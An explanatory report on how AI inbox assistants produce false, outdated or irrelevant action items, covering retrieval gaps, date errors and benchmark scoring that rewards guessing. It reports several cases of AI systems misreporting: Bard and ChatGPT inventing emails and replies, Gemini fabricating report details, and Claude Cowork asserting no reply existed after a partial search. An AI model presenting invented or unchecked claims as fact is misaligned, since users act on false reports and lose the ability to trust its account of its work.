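# False and irrelevant action items from AI assistants that read email

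## What inbox assistants do and how their action items go wrong

An inbox assistant is a program that has permission to read a person's email and tells them what they should do about it. It reads the email using a language model, which is software that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write more. The assistant may produce a to-do list, a morning briefing or a single reminder on a phone. Each entry is an action item, a statement that the user should do something, often with a date and a person attached. Examples are "Pay the plumber by Friday" and "Anna is still waiting for your answer".

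Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all released inbox assistants in 2026. Some of the action items these assistants produce are faulty, meaning that the assistant should not have given them to the user, whether because nobody asked for the task, the date is wrong, or the matter is already closed.

### From email to action item

An assistant reads or changes an account such as Gmail through a software link called a connector. After the user signs in to the mail account once and grants permission, the assistant can send the mail provider requests to search for particular words or return a particular message. Claude Duet, Anthropic's agent for professionals, can connect to more than 6,000 outside apps, according to The Indian Express. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* explains that OpenAI's dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, work with email from Google, Microsoft or iCloud.

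A mailbox can hold tens of thousands of messages, more than a model can usefully read at once, so a retrieval step selects which messages, or parts of messages, the model will read. Anything retrieval leaves out cannot influence the result. *Claude Cowork said nobody replied. The reply was message 28* (Livain, 2026) describes an agent that reported a 28-message thread as unanswered because the search had returned only part of the thread and missed the reply in the last message.

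The assistant then sends the selected text to the model with an instruction such as "list what this person needs to do". Most emails have no field for a task or a due date, so the model has to infer from ordinary prose who wants what from whom, and by when. It generates a date the same way whether or not the date appears in a message, and the user can't see the difference on the screen. To tell them apart, the user needs the source passage, meaning the exact words in an identified message that should support the item. An item without a source passage may still be right, but the user has no quick way to check it.

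A ranking step determines which action items the user sees, in what order, and whether any of them justifies an interruption. In some products this step may be only a further instruction to the model that writes the items. Duet goes through email and calendar each morning and prioritises tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, Anthropic says it is still testing Duet's judgment about when to message people.

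Last, the assistant may act on the item by drafting a reply, booking a slot or starting a payment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot detected the gap, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. This is an approval step, where the assistant must show a proposed action and wait for the user. Duet has one before it sends a message or makes a payment. But an approval step comes late in the sequence, when the user is deciding whether to send the invoice and may approve it without checking that it was missing in the first place.

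### Answering when asked, and speaking up unasked

Some assistants access email only when the user asks a question. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list an iCloud Mail plugin, added to ChatGPT on 27 October 2026, that lets a user find emails or catch up on an inbox, but the user has to start the conversation. A proactive assistant checks accounts on its own schedule and contacts the user without a prompt. ChatGPT Pulse did its research overnight and delivered the results in the morning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). Duet checks connected accounts every few hours. Anthropic explains in the Engadget report that continuous checking would use up a subscriber's plan limits much faster.

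Scheduled tasks fall somewhere in between. The user writes an instruction once ("every Friday, remind me to check apartment listings") and the software carries it out at the set time. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI promotes dots as a way for the user to hand over the search itself and hear back only when something matches. Many products now do all of this in one app, so the distinction describes individual items better than whole products.

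Sending items unprompted and on a schedule affects errors in three ways. First, a person who asks "when is my dental appointment?" has chosen the subject and probably half remembers the answer, so a reply about a meeting with a solicitor would look odd at once. When the assistant chooses the subject, the user may have no expectation to check the item against. Second, a daily briefing has space to fill even on days when nothing happened, so a system that always produces three items may include false or irrelevant ones. Third, a client may cancel just after one check, leaving the assistant unaware of the cancellation until the next. Anthropic itself warns that Duet may miss updates between checks, according to Mint's *Meet Claude Duet*.

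### The main products in late 2026

These products change names and terms quickly, and two of the better-known names are already on their way out.

- Gmail's AI Inbox is a tab that briefs users on their mail and makes to-do lists for things like bills and dental appointments. Munis (2026), in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*, reported it in January as a pilot with "trusted testers".
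- ChatGPT Pulse, a preview for Pro subscribers from September 2025 with Gmail as an optional source, is closing. The help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, gives users 14 days' notice and points them to scheduled tasks, which can produce a morning digest from past chats and from emails about errands, travel, school, bills or appointments.
- Dots are OpenAI's current proactive product. They appeared on 29 September 2026 for Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and on 2 December OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide.
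- Muse is Meta's agent, which came out a few weeks before dots and which Meta markets mainly to consumers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent*.
- Claude Duet opened on 21 October 2026 as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers, as Anthropic's *Release notes* record, with a waiting list and for the United States only. Its daily briefing is a short list of action items from the user's connected apps.
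- Google's Gemini Spark now goes by the name Tasks.

The last name change, from Spark to Tasks, took about a month to reach the whole product. In October, *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) noted that a button labelled "Task" had replaced the Spark name on the Gemini app's home screen. *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (Europa Press, 2026) reported the full renaming on 18 November, along with free access in the United States. *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode* (UA.News), which relays a report in The Verge, adds that access is also free in Canada, Japan, Korea, Australia and India. It mentions one use that depends on email, which is searching for recurring expenses that the user could cancel.

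### Four kinds of faulty item, and the missed item

Action items can be faulty in different ways, and a check that catches one kind of fault can miss another.

- A fabricated item is one that no message or other source available to the assistant supports.
- A distorted item rests on a real message but is wrong in a detail such as the date, amount, person or condition.
- An outdated item was once correct, but somebody has since done, cancelled or changed the thing.
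- An irrelevant item reports a message accurately, but the matter needs no attention from this user now.

The opposite failure is a missed item, a real task in the mail that the assistant did not report. It does not count as a faulty item because the user never sees it.

The following example is invented. Helen Marsh, a sign painter, has six messages in her inbox when her assistant prepares its briefing early on Thursday 12 November 2026.

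| | Sent | From | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 9 Nov | Tom Hale, accountant | I file your VAT return on Friday 20 November. Please send me the signed form by Tuesday 17 November. |
| 2 | Mon 9 Nov | Dental surgery | Please confirm your appointment on Thursday 19 November. |
| 3 | Tue 10 Nov | Dental surgery | Thank you for confirming. See you on the 19th. |
| 4 | Tue 10 Nov | Web host | Your plan runs until August 2027. Renew early, by Friday 13 November, and save 15%. |
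| 5 | Wed 11 Nov | Carla Benn, client | Does 10:00 on Monday still suit you? (Three paragraphs about paint colours follow.) Could you also bring a quote for the second sign? |
| 6 | Wed 11 Nov | Northgate Print | Your 200 leaflets are out for delivery. |

Helen has three things to do. The faulty briefing has five items, only one of which is right.

| Correct list | Faulty list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
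| Tell Carla Benn whether 10:00 on Monday suits | Tell Carla Benn whether 10:00 on Monday suits | Correct |
| Send Tom Hale the signed VAT form by Tuesday 17 November | Send Tom Hale the signed VAT form by Friday 20 November | Distorted |
| Prepare a quote for the second sign for Monday's meeting | (no entry) | Missed |
| (no entry) | Confirm the dental appointment on 19 November | Outdated |
| (no entry) | Renew the web hosting by Friday 13 November to save 15% | Irrelevant |
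| (no entry) | Pay Northgate Print £240 by Friday 13 November | Fabricated |

The Northgate item is fabricated. Northgate Print is a real sender and did write to Helen, but no message mentions a bill, so the duty itself has no support. If Northgate had billed her for £204 and the assistant had written £240, the duty would be real and the item distorted.

A check that searched Tom Hale's message for "20 November" would wrongly pass the VAT item, because the date is there but it is the day he files the return, not the day he needs the form. Even a careful reader of the surgery's first message would accept the dental item, since only the second message shows that Helen has already confirmed. Whether the web hosting item is irrelevant depends on Helen's plans. If she had already been meaning to renew early, it would be a useful reminder, and nothing in the web host's email shows whether she had.

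The kind of error also doesn't show which step caused it. If Carla's request for a quote is missing from Helen's action items, retrieval may have cut off the end of a long message, the model may have stopped at the question about Monday, or the ranking step may have scored the request too low to show.

### Hallucination, precision, recall and abstention

Hallucination is the usual word for model output that presents as fact something its sources do not support. The Northgate bill and the wrong VAT deadline are clear examples. The dental and hosting items are not hallucinations, at least not in any simple sense, because each repeats a request that appears in a message. An assistant that never hallucinated could therefore still give Helen a poor briefing.

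Precision and recall measure how poor a briefing is. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct and relevant. Only one of the five items in Helen's faulty briefing is good, so its precision is 1/5, or 20%. Recall is the share of real tasks in the mail that the assistant reports. Helen has three tasks. The briefing gets the question about Monday right, omits the quote, and mentions the VAT form with the wrong deadline. Recall is 1/3 if the wrong deadline disqualifies the form and 2/3 if mentioning it is enough. Anyone who publishes a recall figure for such a system has to make this choice, and the figure means little to readers who don't know what was chosen.

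The two measures trade off against each other. An assistant that turned every request in the six messages into an item would list the VAT form, the dental confirmation, the hosting renewal, Monday's meeting and the quote. If it got the dates right, it would have perfect recall and a precision of 3/5. A more cautious assistant that showed only the VAT form would have perfect precision and a recall of 1/3. Which is better depends on how much a missed task would harm Helen compared with a false alarm, and the answer may be different for a sign painter with one accountant than for a lawyer with forty court dates.

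An assistant abstains when it reports that it found nothing, or that it could not read the mail, instead of guessing. The two reports need different wording. If the connector's sign-in has expired, the assistant should say "I could not read your mail this morning" so that Helen knows to look for herself. If it says "nothing needs your attention" instead, it has produced no faulty item, but Helen may still miss three tasks.

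### Why the errors are easy to overlook

People connect an assistant to their email so they can stop reading it themselves. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) writes that he did not trust the assistants at first and kept checking his inbox as well. A few months later, he has largely left the inbox to Muse, dots and Duet, all of which send him a summary each morning. He also keeps a checklist in Muse of the messages that need an answer and by when. He still refuses to let the assistants write his replies.

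Siegler finds the agents very good at picking out what matters, and Duet the most useful of them for this. His report has some value because he is a heavy user, but it can only cover what he sees. Someone who no longer opens the inbox can judge the items that arrive, but will learn about the missing ones when another person complains. Siegler's essay is named after an excuse about such a case. He also runs three assistants side by side, which lets him compare them, but most people won't pay to do that.

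Tom's Guide's *Stop prompting ChatGPT* distinguishes doing a task from being responsible for remembering it, and suggests that users let the dot remember return windows, outstanding refunds and late parcels for them. A user who does this gives up the memory that would have helped them notice a false reminder. This is an inference from how the arrangement works, not an experimental result, and some users will no doubt keep checking out of habit.

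The harm depends on the kind of error. If Helen believes the Northgate item, she may pay £240 she does not owe, or spend part of the morning looking for an invoice and then write an embarrassed email to the printer. The VAT form reaches her accountant three days late, on the day he files. She arrives at Monday's meeting without the quote. Even an item she doesn't act on can leave her worrying about a debt, and after enough false alarms she may start skipping the briefing and miss the correct items too.

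The vendors acknowledge some of these problems. At Pulse's launch, OpenAI warned that users might get tips for a project they had already completed, which would be outdated items. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic acknowledges that Duet might misread a thread, which would produce distorted items, or misjudge what is urgent, which would produce irrelevant or missed ones. None of these warnings covers tasks with no message behind them. They also give no frequencies, so prospective users cannot tell from them how often to expect a bad item.

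## Fetching the mail: missed messages, failed searches and invented emails

The software around a model has to fetch the mail before the model can write an action item, and this step can fail in two ways that need different fixes. The model may receive only some of the relevant mail and draw a sensible conclusion that the missing messages would overturn. Or it may receive nothing useful and write about an email that nobody sent. Missing messages are mainly a fault of the surrounding software. Invented emails have more to do with how developers train and score language models, although a failed search can trigger them.

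### What reaches the model

Retrieval usually starts with a search query, which the model may write by turning the user's request into search words. The mail provider returns the matching messages, and the model reads some of them. *My circus, my monkeys*, a 2023 newsletter post from pnote.eu, inferred this sequence from the behaviour of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

The search words may not match the words in the mail. If Helen Marsh's assistant searches for the exact phrase "please confirm", it finds the dental surgery's first message but not the second, which begins "Thank you for confirming". The model receives only the first message, so it lists the outdated request in her briefing. Even a query with an obvious keyword and a date can fail. Yooni, another newsletter writer, asked Bard for weddings attended in 2022 and got one from 2023 and none from 2022.

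Mail providers typically return a long list of matches in pages, and the software has to request each further page. If it stops after the first, the model receives a partial list that looks complete. Bard seems to have had an even tighter limit, because every answer in pnote.eu's tests used at most five emails, including the answer to whether anything in the inbox needed following up. Five emails may be enough for a question about one parcel, but a to-do list based on five will miss tasks and may include a meeting that was cancelled in an email the model never received.

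Software may also shorten individual messages to save space and cost. If it cuts Carla Benn's message partway through the paragraphs about paint colours, her request for a quote becomes a missed item. A cut can also produce a distorted item, for example by removing "unless you pay by direct debit" after "Your payment of £90 is due on Friday".

An attachment may reach the model only as a file name. If a supplier emails Helen "Please find attached" with a file named invoice_1142.pdf, the model can infer that the supplier probably wants payment, but not how much or by when. "Open the supplier's invoice" would be a reasonable action item. If the item gives an amount and a date, they came from somewhere other than the invoice.

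When the sign-in to an account expires, the provider refuses the request and returns an error. Some software passes this error on to the model, but other software catches it and passes an empty list instead. That looks the same as having no new mail, so the model writes "nothing needs your attention". An assistant can also cite an email when no account is connected, as Meta's Muse has done without a Gmail connection. A connector can also change while it still works. In the forum post *Gmail label bridge on Claude Cowork just broke*, mangoe complained that an overnight update had removed the thread identifier, the code that ties a message to its conversation. Without this code, an assistant may still find a request and its answer, but it has a harder time telling that they belong together.

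Having several email accounts causes a similar problem. If Helen answers a client from her private account and the assistant reads only her business account, the model receives the client's question without her answer and lists a reply as an action item. If she forwards a bill from one account to the other, the model may receive it twice and list two payments.

### The reply in message 28

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from Anthropic, missed the last message of a 28-message thread. Remco Livain uses it every day to compare his open tasks with his email and tick off or flag anything he is waiting for. One morning it reported that the other side of the thread had stopped replying, although the reply had arrived days earlier.

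The search had found the right thread, but the connector returned a preview with only the oldest few messages, and the agent mistook the end of the preview for the end of the conversation. Livain insists that this was not a hallucination, because the conclusion followed from the text the agent had. The preview did not include message 28, so no model could have found it there, though a stronger one might have opened the whole thread. His account is one user's reconstruction, without published logs, but it fits the error well.

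The agent could truthfully have reported that it had found no reply. It reported that there was none. "No reply was found" describes a search, while "no reply exists" describes the world, and the step from one to the other is safe only if the search would have shown a reply had there been one. A little probability shows how much depends on this. Let *q* be the chance, before anyone searches, that a reply exists, and *d* the chance that the search shows an existing reply. If the search shows none, the chance that a reply exists anyway is

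*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

If the chance of a reply was even (*q* = 0.5), a thorough search (*d* = 0.95) that finds nothing lowers it to about 5%. A search that catches half of all replies lowers it only to 33%. A preview that holds only the oldest messages of a long thread will practically never show a new reply, so *d* is close to zero and the chance stays near 50%. The agent had learned almost nothing about whether anyone had replied, and it didn't indicate this in its report.

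When an assistant reports that Anna has not replied, it cannot point the user to a message that confirms this, as it could if she had replied. Only a record of the search can support the claim: which mailboxes the software searched, how far back it looked, and whether it read the thread to the end. Even a complete search of her emails would miss a reply by telephone. If the claim is wrong, the user typically sends a reminder to someone who has already answered.

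Fetching the newest message would have helped Livain, but it doesn't solve every problem with long threads. In *MCP feedback on daily usage*, a post on the user forum of the email software Front, a customer complains that Claude occasionally misses information from earlier in a long conversation. The customer doesn't know whether a length limit is the cause. If it is, the software is dropping earlier messages; otherwise, the model received the text but failed to use it, and better retrieval wouldn't help.

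### Emails that nobody sent

In September 2023 Google let Bard read users' Gmail, and Kevin Roose of The New York Times tried it. In his column, which Jordan News reprinted, he describes asking Bard to analyse all his mail and name his biggest psychological issues. Bard answered that he worried about the future, and said he had written in an email that he was stressed about work and afraid of failing. Roose did not remember the email, so he asked Bard when he had written it.

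Bard then produced an email about a biography of Elon Musk, with a subject line. A link below the answer led to a real message, a newsletter containing a review of a book about Musk. Roose opened the review and did not find the quoted sentence. Bard had invented the quotation and falsely attributed it to him. The link made the answer look better supported than it was, but it also allowed Roose to discover the error.

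Roose told Bard to use only emails he had sent. It returned one to a friend in which he doubted his talent as an investor, but Bard had invented that email too, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Google's new Gmail tool is hallucinating emails that don't exist*. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's director at Google, told Roose that the feature was mostly for retrieving and summarising and might still fail on harder requests. Das (2023), in *Cooking Up*, thought that Google might have rushed the release. This failure is three years old and Bard no longer exists, so the case cannot show how often current assistants invent emails.

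But the problem persisted in Gemini, Bard's successor. The Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini invented senders and an email account for a user named Olson. User forums contain similar, unverified stories that show what such an error looks like to the user. In *chatGPT gmail integration snafu!!*, simmerskool describes giving ChatGPT access to a new Gmail account and having it write to two companies about some technical equipment. About twelve hours later, ChatGPT reported that both had replied. Its summary of the second reply gave the dimensions of an opening, 44 × 48 mm, and mentioned an attached diagram. Some of the details contradicted each other, so the user logged in to read the original before asking the company to clarify, and found that there was no second reply. If the details had been consistent, the user might have written to the company about an email it never sent.

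Another user, in the forum thread *Gemini fabricating information*, described asking Gemini for a technical summary of 59 emails. The first report covered about 20 of them. The user then split the emails into three batches, and Gemini quickly wrote a polished report on the full set, but it included details that were in none of the emails.

In both forum cases, the user asked the assistant what had gone wrong. ChatGPT admitted it had invented the reply, and Gemini described a "cascading failure in its memory". The user can confirm ChatGPT's admission by checking the inbox. Gemini's explanation, however, is also generated text, and Gemini may have had no more access to the cause than the user did.

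### Why a model fills the gap

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, which teaches it what emails, invoices and reminders usually look like. After a line about 200 leaflets from a printer, a bill is likely to come next, usually with an amount and a date. Because this training rewarded likely text, the model can produce a bill with those details even when there is none in the mailbox.

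*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why language models get some kinds of facts wrong more often than others. It compares writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, when half the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The paper proves that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging, minus two corrections that are typically small. The model rarely misjudges spelling because spelling follows patterns, whereas birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the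 first stage of training.

That figure doesn't carry over to email. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory treats whatever the training documents contain as fact. The amount Helen owes her printer isn't in any training document, and is only in her mail, if anywhere. The reason behind the figure still applies, because no pattern connects a printer's name to the amount of a particular bill, so a model without the bill can only produce a typical amount.

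Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models undermines this. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer on such a test loses no points. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

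OpenAI's summary also gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column below is calculated from the other figures, with one point subtracted for every wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors are free | Score if each error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

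o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, it should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with 3 and 90% with 9.

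Giving the model a search tool does not change this. The paper's argument covers models with retrieval, since a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Suppose a test asks which weekday a bill is due, and the search returns nothing. A random guess earns a fifth of a point on average, while "I could not find the bill" earns zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly argues that if developers train a model by rewarding only the right number on school mathematics problems, the model is never rewarded for refusing to answer, and its habit of always answering spreads to tasks where refusing would be correct. The paper attributes some tool hallucination (roughly, a model's inventions about the outside software it can use) to this habit.

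*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument, reports a test of a simple safeguard on four 2025 models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without the safeguard. With it, the model generated two answers, compared them, and gave an answer only if they agreed. The safeguard reduced all four models' wrong answers but also their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but with a penalty of one point per error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models' scores also improved under that penalty.

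#### Objections to the scoring argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that hallucination comes mainly from bad incentives that better tests could fix. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and that scoring adds to it. The paper also identifies human ratings as a cause, because the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

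Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination isn't inevitable, because one could build a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". That proves the point in principle, though few people would want such an assistant. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. This is some evidence that scoring is one cause of hallucination in practice, but it doesn't rule out a structural cause.

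Wei Xing, a university mathematician writing for The Conversation, doubts that companies will want this fix. He argues that users like confident answers to any question, and that assessing confidence takes more computation than guessing. The first argument may apply to a morning briefing, where "I don't know" can make the product look broken. The second is weaker for mail than for general knowledge, because ordinary software can record whether a mail search succeeded with very little computation, whereas a model's confidence about someone's birthday is hard to establish.

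None of this work tested inbox assistants. It explains why a model would tend to guess when the mail is missing, but it doesn't measure how often Duet or dots do so.

#### Headings that expect content

The layout of a briefing can add to the pressure to invent items. Anthropic's *Build a daily briefing across your tools* offers a template for Cowork that asks for the tasks due this week and whatever is blocking them, with more context for urgent items. The resulting briefing is arranged by priority, which is useful on a busy day. When nothing is urgent, a model that has just written the heading "Urgent" still has to continue, and in the text it learned from, something urgent usually follows. Roose's request had the same flaw, since it asked for his biggest psychological issues and didn't allow for the possibility that his mail revealed none. The idea that such headings cause false items is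 an inference from how models continue text, not a measured effect. A developer can easily test it by running the same template on an inbox with no tasks in it.

#### Memory and earlier chat mistaken for mail

A model's input usually contains more than mail. It may include the current conversation, notes the assistant has kept from earlier ones, and the user's standing instructions. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, for instance, can build a digest from past chats as well as emails. All of this reaches the model as text, and unless the software labels each piece, the model has little basis for distinguishing something the user once wondered about from something a supplier wrote.

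Helen's false bill could have come from an old estimate. If she had asked her assistant in October what 200 leaflets might cost, it might have estimated £240 and kept that figure in its notes. When it read on 12 November that leaflets from Northgate Print were out for delivery, it could have combined the two and told her to pay Northgate £240, although nobody had billed her.

The false reply in simmerskool's account may have a similar origin. ChatGPT had helped write the question to the company, so the conversation already contained the subject, the equipment and the kind of answer that would be welcome. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that this was the source, and a guess would look the same to the user. Either way, software that prepares briefings should label every piece of text with its origin, and a briefing item based only on chat or memory should not mention an email.

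### Remedies at the fetching step

The most direct remedy is to distinguish a fetch that failed from one that found no messages. A connector should return a status of "complete", "partial" or "failed" along with the messages. If the status is "failed", the program can show a fixed sentence without calling the model, so the model cannot invent a briefing. If it is "partial", the briefing should list what is missing. Helen's assistant might use wording like this.

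| What happened | What the assistant tells Helen |
|---|---|
| The search finished and found no requests | I checked your business mail from Monday to Thursday and found nothing you need to do. |
| The software read only the first page of results | I read the newest 50 of 180 messages. The rest may contain tasks. |
| The connector returned a preview of a thread | I found no reply in the part of this thread I could read. |
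| The attachment would not open | A supplier sent a PDF that I could not read. It may be an invoice. |
| The sign-in to one of two accounts had expired | I could not read your private mail. The items below come from your business mail only. |

Reading threads to the end prevents the error Livain encountered. He now requires the agent to open the whole thread and read the last message first, instead of judging the thread from the search preview. He also extended the search period to seven days so that the agent doesn't miss a reply over a weekend or a few days of travel. Writing the rule took him ten minutes, though he gives no count of errors before and after. harper.blog (2025) publishes its author's instructions to Claude for handling his inbox, which also begin with finding and retrieving the original thread.

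Such a rule makes the model read 28 messages where it used to read a few, which adds up on a large mailbox. A sensible compromise is to let the model choose threads from previews and require a full read only before it says anything about a thread's status. The model may also fail to follow the rule, which is only text in its instructions. A check in code is more reliable, because the program can refuse to display "no reply" unless it has logged fetching the latest message in the thread. After the invented reply, simmerskool made ChatGPT agree to "The Rule", under which it would report only what was in the inbox. Such a promise may help for a while, but it gives the model no new way to tell what is in the inbox.

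The software should also keep a log for every briefing, recording the accounts it searched, the query and the dates, the number of matches, the pages it fetched, the messages it opened in full, and the attachments it skipped. The software has to create this record because the model's own statement that it checked the inbox may be as unreliable as the rest of its output. Even a partial record can help users. Bard listed the emails it had used for each answer, and pnote.eu discovered the limit of five from that list.

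Last, the instructions should allow an empty list. They should set no minimum number of items, tell the model to omit empty headings, and state that "nothing to do" is a correct result when the search has finished. A developer can also tell the model how heavily to weigh errors. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach, which states the payoffs for answering and for abstaining in the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. For a briefing, the prompt might tell the model to list a payment only if it is more than 90% sure that a message asks for it, because listing a false payment does nine times as much harm as listing a correct one does good.

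Wording alone is unlikely to be enough. Kalai and colleagues told their four models that "I don't know" would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error. The models abstained more often, but without the safeguard of comparing two answers, all four still scored below zero under those penalties, which is worse than answering nothing. Permission to stay silent can also make an assistant leave out real tasks, if it lists only what it is nearly certain of. For Helen, missing a VAT form may be worse than checking a printer's email needlessly, so her assistant could include a doubtful request in the briefing as a question, with a link to the message.

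## Reading the task, the person responsible and the date

Even when retrieval delivers the right message in full, the model can misread it. To write a correct action item, it has to work out six things:

- whether the message contains a request or a promise at all
- who has to act
- what that person has to do
- by when
- on what condition
- whether a later message changes any of this

One mistake is enough to spoil an action item. If a model got each of the six right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, only about 74% of its items would be fully correct (0.95 to the sixth power). This figure is rough because errors probably cluster in badly written messages, which would leave more items fully correct.

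Requests and promises are hard to recognise because people rarely label them. Carla Benn's "Could you also bring a quote for the second sign?" is a request phrased as a question. Tom Hale's "I file your VAT return on Friday 20 November" is a promise that creates a task for him. If Helen Marsh writes to a client "I'll send you a sketch tomorrow", she has given herself a task, and the only record of it may be in her sent mail. "We must have lunch some time" usually creates no task.

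### Task extraction before chatbots

Corston-Oliver, Ringger and colleagues (2004), in *Task-Focused Summarization of Email*, based email summaries on the tasks in the message. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) returned to the idea in *Smart To-Do* and noted that most work since then had gone into summarising threads or detecting tasks, and much less into summaries built around a task.

Smart To-Do covers only promises by the sender of an email, such as "I'll get back to you". It ignores requests to the recipient, so it would find none of Helen's three tasks. The researchers used an archive of 938,035 emails from the mailboxes of 279 employees. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, first estimated how likely each sentence was to contain a promise. About one in seven of the sentences it picked out contained no promise (86% precision), and it missed about one in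 six real promises (84% recall).

A second program then wrote the to-do item. It could copy names, dates and other words directly from the email, and it also received sentences from the previous message in the thread. Among 100 emails that the researchers examined by hand, 44 answered an earlier message, and 31 of those earlier messages contained a sentence that helped to explain the task. Without such a sentence, someone reading the to-do item "I shall take a look at it" may not know what "it" is.

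Mukherjee and colleagues scored each item by comparing it with one that a person had written for the same email. They used two measures of shared wording, both of which run from 0 to 1. BLEU counts short sequences of words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The best version scored 0.23 on BLEU and 0.63 on ROUGE-L. Items that two people wrote for the same email scored 0.21 and 0.60 against each other, and the researchers concluded that their system performed about as well as humans.

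That conclusion holds for wording, but shared wording is a poor measure of whether an item is correct. Suppose the correct item is "Send Tom Hale the signed VAT form by Tuesday 17 November", but the assistant gives the date as "Friday 20 November". The deadline is wrong, yet nine of the eleven words still match, so the item gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.82, well above the system's average.

The published samples contain errors of this sort. For an email about "Bug 62", the system wrote "Take a look at periodic and get back to Raymond". In another email, the sender promised to keep three recipients posted about a paper. The system named only one of them and misspelt her name. The human reference spelt her name correctly but also left out the other two, so a system could match it perfectly and still omit them.

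### Finding the task and working out the date

Recent tests suggest that language models find a task much more reliably than they work out its date. In *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) had a language model write 2,000 doctors' notes from prepared facts, so they knew the right answer for each one. Like email, the notes mention an action and a time in ordinary prose ("MRI brain in two weeks"). The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

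| System | F1 for the action | F1 for the action with its date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, without extra training | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, trained on similar notes | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Small model finds the phrases, ordinary code computes the date | 0.997 | 0.997 |

These figures come from 259 notes about types of action that also appeared in the training notes. Some errors were obvious, such as when GPT-4o-mini turned "in approximately two months" into a date 304 days before the visit. Others were easy to miss, such as 60 days instead of 63 for a "9-week follow-up".

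However, the gap in the table probably exaggerates the models' weakness. The answer key counts every month as 30 days and accepts only an exact match. Two months after 10 January 2026 is 10 March, which is 59 days later, so a model that gave the ordinary calendar answer would have lost the point. The third system's code uses the same 30-day rule as the key, so it avoids this penalty. Laufer and colleagues don't report how much of the gap comes from this convention, but they acknowledge that a language model with a calculator would close most of it.

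How accurately a model reports a date depends largely on whether it can copy the date or has to compute it. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model filled in forms from ultrasound reports and got 97.3% of the date fields right. In *Date Fragments* (2025), GPT-4o-mini scored 53.2% when it had to resolve a date from the surrounding text and 56.7% on date arithmetic. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested several models on 500 realistically worded calendar questions, including questions about clock changes, time zones and business days. GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%, while the open models that produced usable answers scored between 10% and 28%. Some of the lost points were for format, and one open model, Phi-4, rose from 28% to 45% when the prompt explained the required format.

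A model can also misdate an event when it is only summarising. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports that 23 of 103 summaries received less than a full score for faithfulness to the record. One of the three main types of error was giving wrong dates or putting events in the wrong order.

Most of these models are small, and several are old, so the figures may not apply to the models behind Claude Duet or dots. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 206 tasks in an artificial office mailbox with a calendar, contacts and a to-do list. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its requests to the mail software ran without an error. A request can run without an error and still fetch the wrong message. Sonnet passed eight of nine tasks about folders, but only one of twelve that involved reading the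 calendar and two of twelve that involved changing it.

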